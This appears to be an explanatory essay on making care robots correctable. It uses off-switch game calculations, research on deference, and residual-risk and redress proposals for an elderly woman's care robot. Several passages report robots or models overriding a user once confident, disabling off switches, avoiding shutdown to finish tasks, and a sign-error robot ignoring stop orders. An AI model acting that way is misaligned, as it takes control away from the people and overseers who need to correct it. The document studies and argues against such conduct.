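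Suppose the 82-year-old woman has refused her tablets and the robot is considering a call to the nurse. The call is worth +10 if she is unwell and would be glad of the help, and −20 if she is fine and would feel spied on. The robot assigns these cases probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, so calling at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. Switching itself off is worth 0. If she is a perfect judge of what is good for her, she will allow a good call and stop a bad one, so waiting for her decision is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6.

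Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in general that if the person always judges correctly, waiting is never worse than the other options, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks its plan could turn out well or badly. But the robot has to believe that the person's decision depends on what is good for her. If it expected to be switched off at random, it would gain nothing by leaving the switch alone.

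Real people make mistakes. If the woman makes the wrong decision one time in five, waiting is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 20 = 3.2 and is still the best option. Waiting is no longer the best option if the robot becomes 95% sure that the call is good.

| Probability that the call is good | Call at once | Switch off | Wait for a perfect judge | Wait for someone who errs one time in five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
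| 0.6 | −2 | 0 | 6 | 3.2 |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 0 | 9.5 | 7.4 |

A robot that is 95% sure calls the nurse without asking, because the expected payoff is 8.5, compared with 7.4 for asking. With these payoffs and this error rate, the robot starts to override the woman once it is about 89% sure. Whether she can correct it therefore depends on how sure it is that it is right and how often it thinks she is wrong.

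Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, derive a general formula for the value of waiting, which amounts to

p(1 − e₁)G − (1 − p)e₂L

Let p be the probability that the action is good, G the average gain if it is, and L the average loss if it isn't. The person stops a good action with probability e₁ and allows a bad one with probability e₂. When the robot is 95% sure the action is good, the woman's mistaken refusals lose 1.9 and her mistaken approvals only 0.2. If she says no whenever she is in doubt, the robot will rate her judgment as poor, even if her caution is sensible.

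Sometimes a machine should ignore the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. They want designers to represent a robot's uncertainty accurately, because an overconfident robot is hard to correct and an underconfident one is of little use. But the woman is a clear-headed adult, and the model does not account for her right to decide. It lets the robot override her merely because she is wrong one time in five. A designer who thinks that right matters has to add it as a limit outside the calculation.

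### Objections to the off-switch model

Even a small chance of a misleading answer can stop a robot from asking. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) imagines an assistant that is 90% sure its user would like an expensive hotel. Booking at once has an expected value of 40, while asking first has an expected value of 40.5 if her answers are always reliable. If her answers mislead the assistant more than about 1.2% of the time, because it mishears her or she deceives herself, it does better by booking without asking.

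The assistant's estimate that little is at stake depends on its starting probabilities, but the model was supposed to spare designers from having to describe human values correctly in advance. Neth also points out that a robot could want information without giving up control, since it could listen to Alice's answer and then ignore it.

The original model also assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, an assistant has some code for deleting files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs an old or new operating system, and only the assistant knows which of the two the code suits. New code crashes the old system, so if the assistant always asks before running code, a user with the old system always refuses, even when the code would have worked. The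 average payoff is then 1. It rises to 1.75 if the assistant asks only about new code and runs old code without asking, since old code does little harm on either system.

A robot may therefore have a good reason not to defer even to a perfectly rational person. If it can tell her everything it has observed, it can safely leave the decision to her. But Garber and colleagues show that exchanging limited information sometimes makes a robot defer less. Before the care robot asks about calling the nurse, it should at least tell the woman how many missed doses the dispenser shows.

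A robot may also stop being uncertain about people's values. According to Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, a robot might do even better by learning those values from watching people, after which it would no longer need to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and only then decide. Either outcome would matter more if the robot became sure of the wrong values, which could happen because it can't tell people's values from their mistakes by their behaviour alone.

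Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show how this can happen in a very simple task. A person and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes, and only the person knows which. At one point, the shape she wants needs a block at the side, while the other shape can take one at the side or on top. If the robot starts with a probability of 0.3 for the right shape, a block at the side raises this only to 0.46, so the robot goes on to complete the wrong one. Whenever it starts more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape, none of her moves can stop it from building that shape.

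They solve this by having the robot assume that she chooses her moves partly to inform it, so the block at the side becomes a clear signal. They prove that this works for tasks in which one move can identify each goal. The woman in the flat could simply tell the robot it was wrong, but the robot would still have to give her words enough weight.

Correcting a robot would be hard if it had no way to represent the person's reason for the correction. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows that a robot that works out what an imperfect person wants can do better than one that always obeys, provided its model of her is right. If the model leaves out something she cares about, such as dizziness, the robot disobeys too often. Including irrelevant features makes it more obedient, so Milli and colleagues recommend including too many features rather than too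 few.

Programming errors are a more basic problem. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considers a robot with a one-in-ten chance of a sign error that makes a large loss look like a large gain. The faulty robot doesn't suspect the error, so an order to stop gives it no reason to change course. Programming it to stop on command prevents the loss, unless it can avoid situations where people can give the command. A large reward for stopping doesn't solve this, because robots without the error then switch themselves off too. Carey would rather rely on one small, verified module than on an error-free reward function.

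The AI models that direct today's robots are not built around this calculation, and their developers may have to train them to defer. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a proposal by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in which developers reward deference and penalise attempts to avoid shutdown until deference becomes stable. It is difficult to make that deference carry over to situations unlike those in training. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reviews tests in which some models avoided shutdown to finish a task, though clearer instructions greatly reduced or eliminated this behaviour.

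### Accepting some misalignment

People often stop a robot too late to prevent its mistake. Van Lier and colleagues expect such mistakes to continue because they hold that full alignment is impossible. People disagree about which values to choose and who should choose them, values change, and engineering has limits. In the case of the refused tablets, the rule about telling relatives may come from a committee that the daughter has never met, and families may later expect more privacy than the rule gives them.

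Changing values show only that a maker can't align a robot once and for all, since the maker could update it as values change. But van Lier and colleagues also point out that a closely aligned robot can still do something unacceptable, which holds even if full alignment is possible. A robot that treats the woman well on 999 evenings and forces a tablet into her mouth on the next has an excellent average, but nobody should accept its behaviour.

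They compare the designer's task to building a playground. Some children will fall, but the designer can make sure that they don't fall far or land on anything hard. The potential for harm that remains after all the chosen safety measures are in place is the *residual risk*. Van Lier and colleagues would accept a robot's residual risk under three conditions:

- It is *limited*. Besides how likely and how severe the harm is, this depends on how many people could suffer it, how vulnerable they are, and whether anyone can reverse it. Frequent small failures may be tolerable if they are easy to repair.
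- It is *justified*. The risk must not fall unfairly on one group, and those who bear it need protection and a way to obtain redress.
- Its assessment is *open to revision* when circumstances change or new dangers appear.

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act contains a similar idea. Once its duties apply, paragraph 5 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to ensure that both the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk are judged acceptable. The Act doesn't fully specify what "acceptable" means, and van Lier and colleagues offer their conditions as a way to fill the gap.

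They also draw on Kate Darling's comparison between robots and animals. People live with dogs that do not share their values, because they know roughly what a dog can and can't do and adapt their behaviour and surroundings accordingly. Robots could likewise be unpredictable within limits that people understand. This is a useful reminder that people can adapt too, so not everything depends on the robot behaving well. But a company can change the behaviour of all its robots overnight with a software update, whereas a dog's bad habit is confined to that dog.

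To put this into practice, van Lier and colleagues propose four stages:

1. *System alignment.* Developers make the robot reliable and match its appearance to its abilities. For example, they might remove eyes that cannot see or stop calling the robot a "friend".
2. *Context alignment.* A group of experts decides whether the robot suits a particular place and role. It might approve the care robot only with a locking dispenser, or send it back to the developers.
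3. *Normative alignment.* The robot starts work in an organisation, such as a hospital, where several people oversee it and gradually widen its role. They phase out behaviour that helps some people but harms others, and set limits on what it may learn.
4. *Individual alignment.* The robot enters private homes and learns how each owner wants to be helped, within those limits.

### Who judges the risk and who goes first

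The experts in the context stage might include regulators, practitioners, ethicists and other stakeholders. Van Lier and colleagues do not say who would make sure that everyone follows the stages. The question of who chooses the values therefore becomes a question of who decides which risks are acceptable.

Van Lier and colleagues cite the philosopher Behnam Taebi, who argues that a majority's acceptance of a technology doesn't make its risks ethically acceptable. People may accept it because they lack information or have no realistic alternative. Experts' acceptance isn't enough either, because they can easily accept a risk that none of them will bear. They would also rely on the developers' documents, which may leave out problems the developers never looked for. Patients should therefore be members of the group, with a veto over serious risks that fall mainly on them.

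Staged trials protect later users better than early users. Suppose a maker tests 50 care robots in care homes for 90 evenings, or 4,500 robot-evenings, without a serious incident. By the 3/*n* rule, the true rate is probably below about one incident per 1,500 robot-evenings. At that upper limit, 10,000 robots in private homes would still have six or seven serious incidents a night.

A care home is also a poor substitute for the woman's flat. Its staff may hear a fall and come to help, whereas she lives alone. A robot there might rightly learn to report every missed dose to whoever is on duty, but in her flat it should not report every missed dose to her daughter.

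The residents who take part may be frail and unable to move elsewhere. Van Lier and colleagues follow Ibo van de Poel in treating the introduction of such technology as a social experiment that puts people's well-being first and stops if the risks become unacceptable. Medical research suggests more safeguards. Residents should be able to refuse the robot without losing any care, and someone independent of the maker should be able to end the trial under rules agreed beforehand. Someone still has to try the robot first, but only residents who have agreed to take part should do so, and they should be able to withdraw later.

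### When values change after the robot arrives

Approval can also go out of date. Van Lier and colleagues give the example of playground equipment that was safe when workers installed it but now burns children in hotter weather. A care robot's surroundings and the values it is supposed to serve can change too.

After a fall, the woman might decide that she does want her daughter to receive nightly reports. A robot with fixed settings would keep withholding them, while one that adapted by itself might treat a week of fear as a lasting change. Nobody can tell from the robot's log whether the change is lasting, so somebody needs to ask her, and ask again once she has recovered.

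The robot could obey at once when told to do less, but ask for confirmation before doing more. If its user tells it to stop sending reports to her daughter, it should stop immediately, but if she tells it to start, it could wait until she has confirmed this with the nurse, because nobody can take back a report that her daughter has read. This rule would need exceptions, since turning off a fall alarm also reduces what the robot does but could leave her on the floor all night.

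A robot that keeps learning may change for the worse. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes how a system that modifies itself to score well on a narrow measure could lose concepts such as consent because they seem unnecessary for the score. It would then treat people's corrections about consent as noise or isolated exceptions. This argument is theoretical rather than based on faults in robots on sale, but it gives makers a reason to retest a robot after it has been learning in a home for some time.

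### Stopping, handing over and putting things right

Carey's argument supports a stop button that works without the AI model's cooperation. Pressing it should put the robot in a safe state, which does not always mean cutting the power. If the robot is helping the woman out of the bath, it has to keep supporting her until she can sit down.

Anyone in the flat should be able to stop the robot, including a neighbour who has never used it, but only the woman or the nurse should be able to restart it. The same principle can settle the dispute over the daughter's call. If the woman says "stop", the robot should obey her, because it can make the call later but can't undo it.

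Taking control of a robot needs more care than stopping it. Milli and colleagues point out that a driverless car should yield to an owner who thinks it is going too fast in the snow, but should not let a child turn on manual driving by accident. China's guidelines require a way for people to take over, but a person also needs enough time and information to use it. If the care robot hands a decision to the nurse, it should tell her what the woman refused and what it was about to do. It also needs a safe way to wait for her reply, because she may be driving.

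Investigators need a record to find out what went wrong. In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry an "ethical black box", similar to an aircraft's flight recorder, which would log what a robot sensed and its relevant internal states. The care robot's log should also include people's instructions, every use of the stop button and the software version. If a message reached the daughter, an investigator could see whether she had changed a setting, the robot had misheard her mother, or an update had altered the rule.

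A recorder in a bedroom is itself a privacy risk. The robot could keep a record of its decisions for months but delete images within hours unless there has been an accident. The woman should be able to see the record, and her daughter should need her permission to see it.

She also needs somewhere to complain. Staff on the maker's helpline may listen more to her daughter, who is the customer. An independent body could take complaints from anyone the robot affects and order the maker to check every robot with the same software. Van Lier and colleagues suggest a team that can disable a malfunctioning robot and remove it from the home, and insurance to compensate people it has harmed. But if the team takes away the woman's robot, somebody still has to bring her tablets the next day, so the remedy should include a replacement.

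Some harms are difficult to compensate. Product liability law mainly covers injury and damaged property, so the woman may get nothing if the robot reveals a secret. Even if she were paid, her daughter would still know about the missed doses. The maker can still admit the mistake and correct the fault in every robot that has it. Any compensation should go to the woman, even though her daughter paid for the robot.
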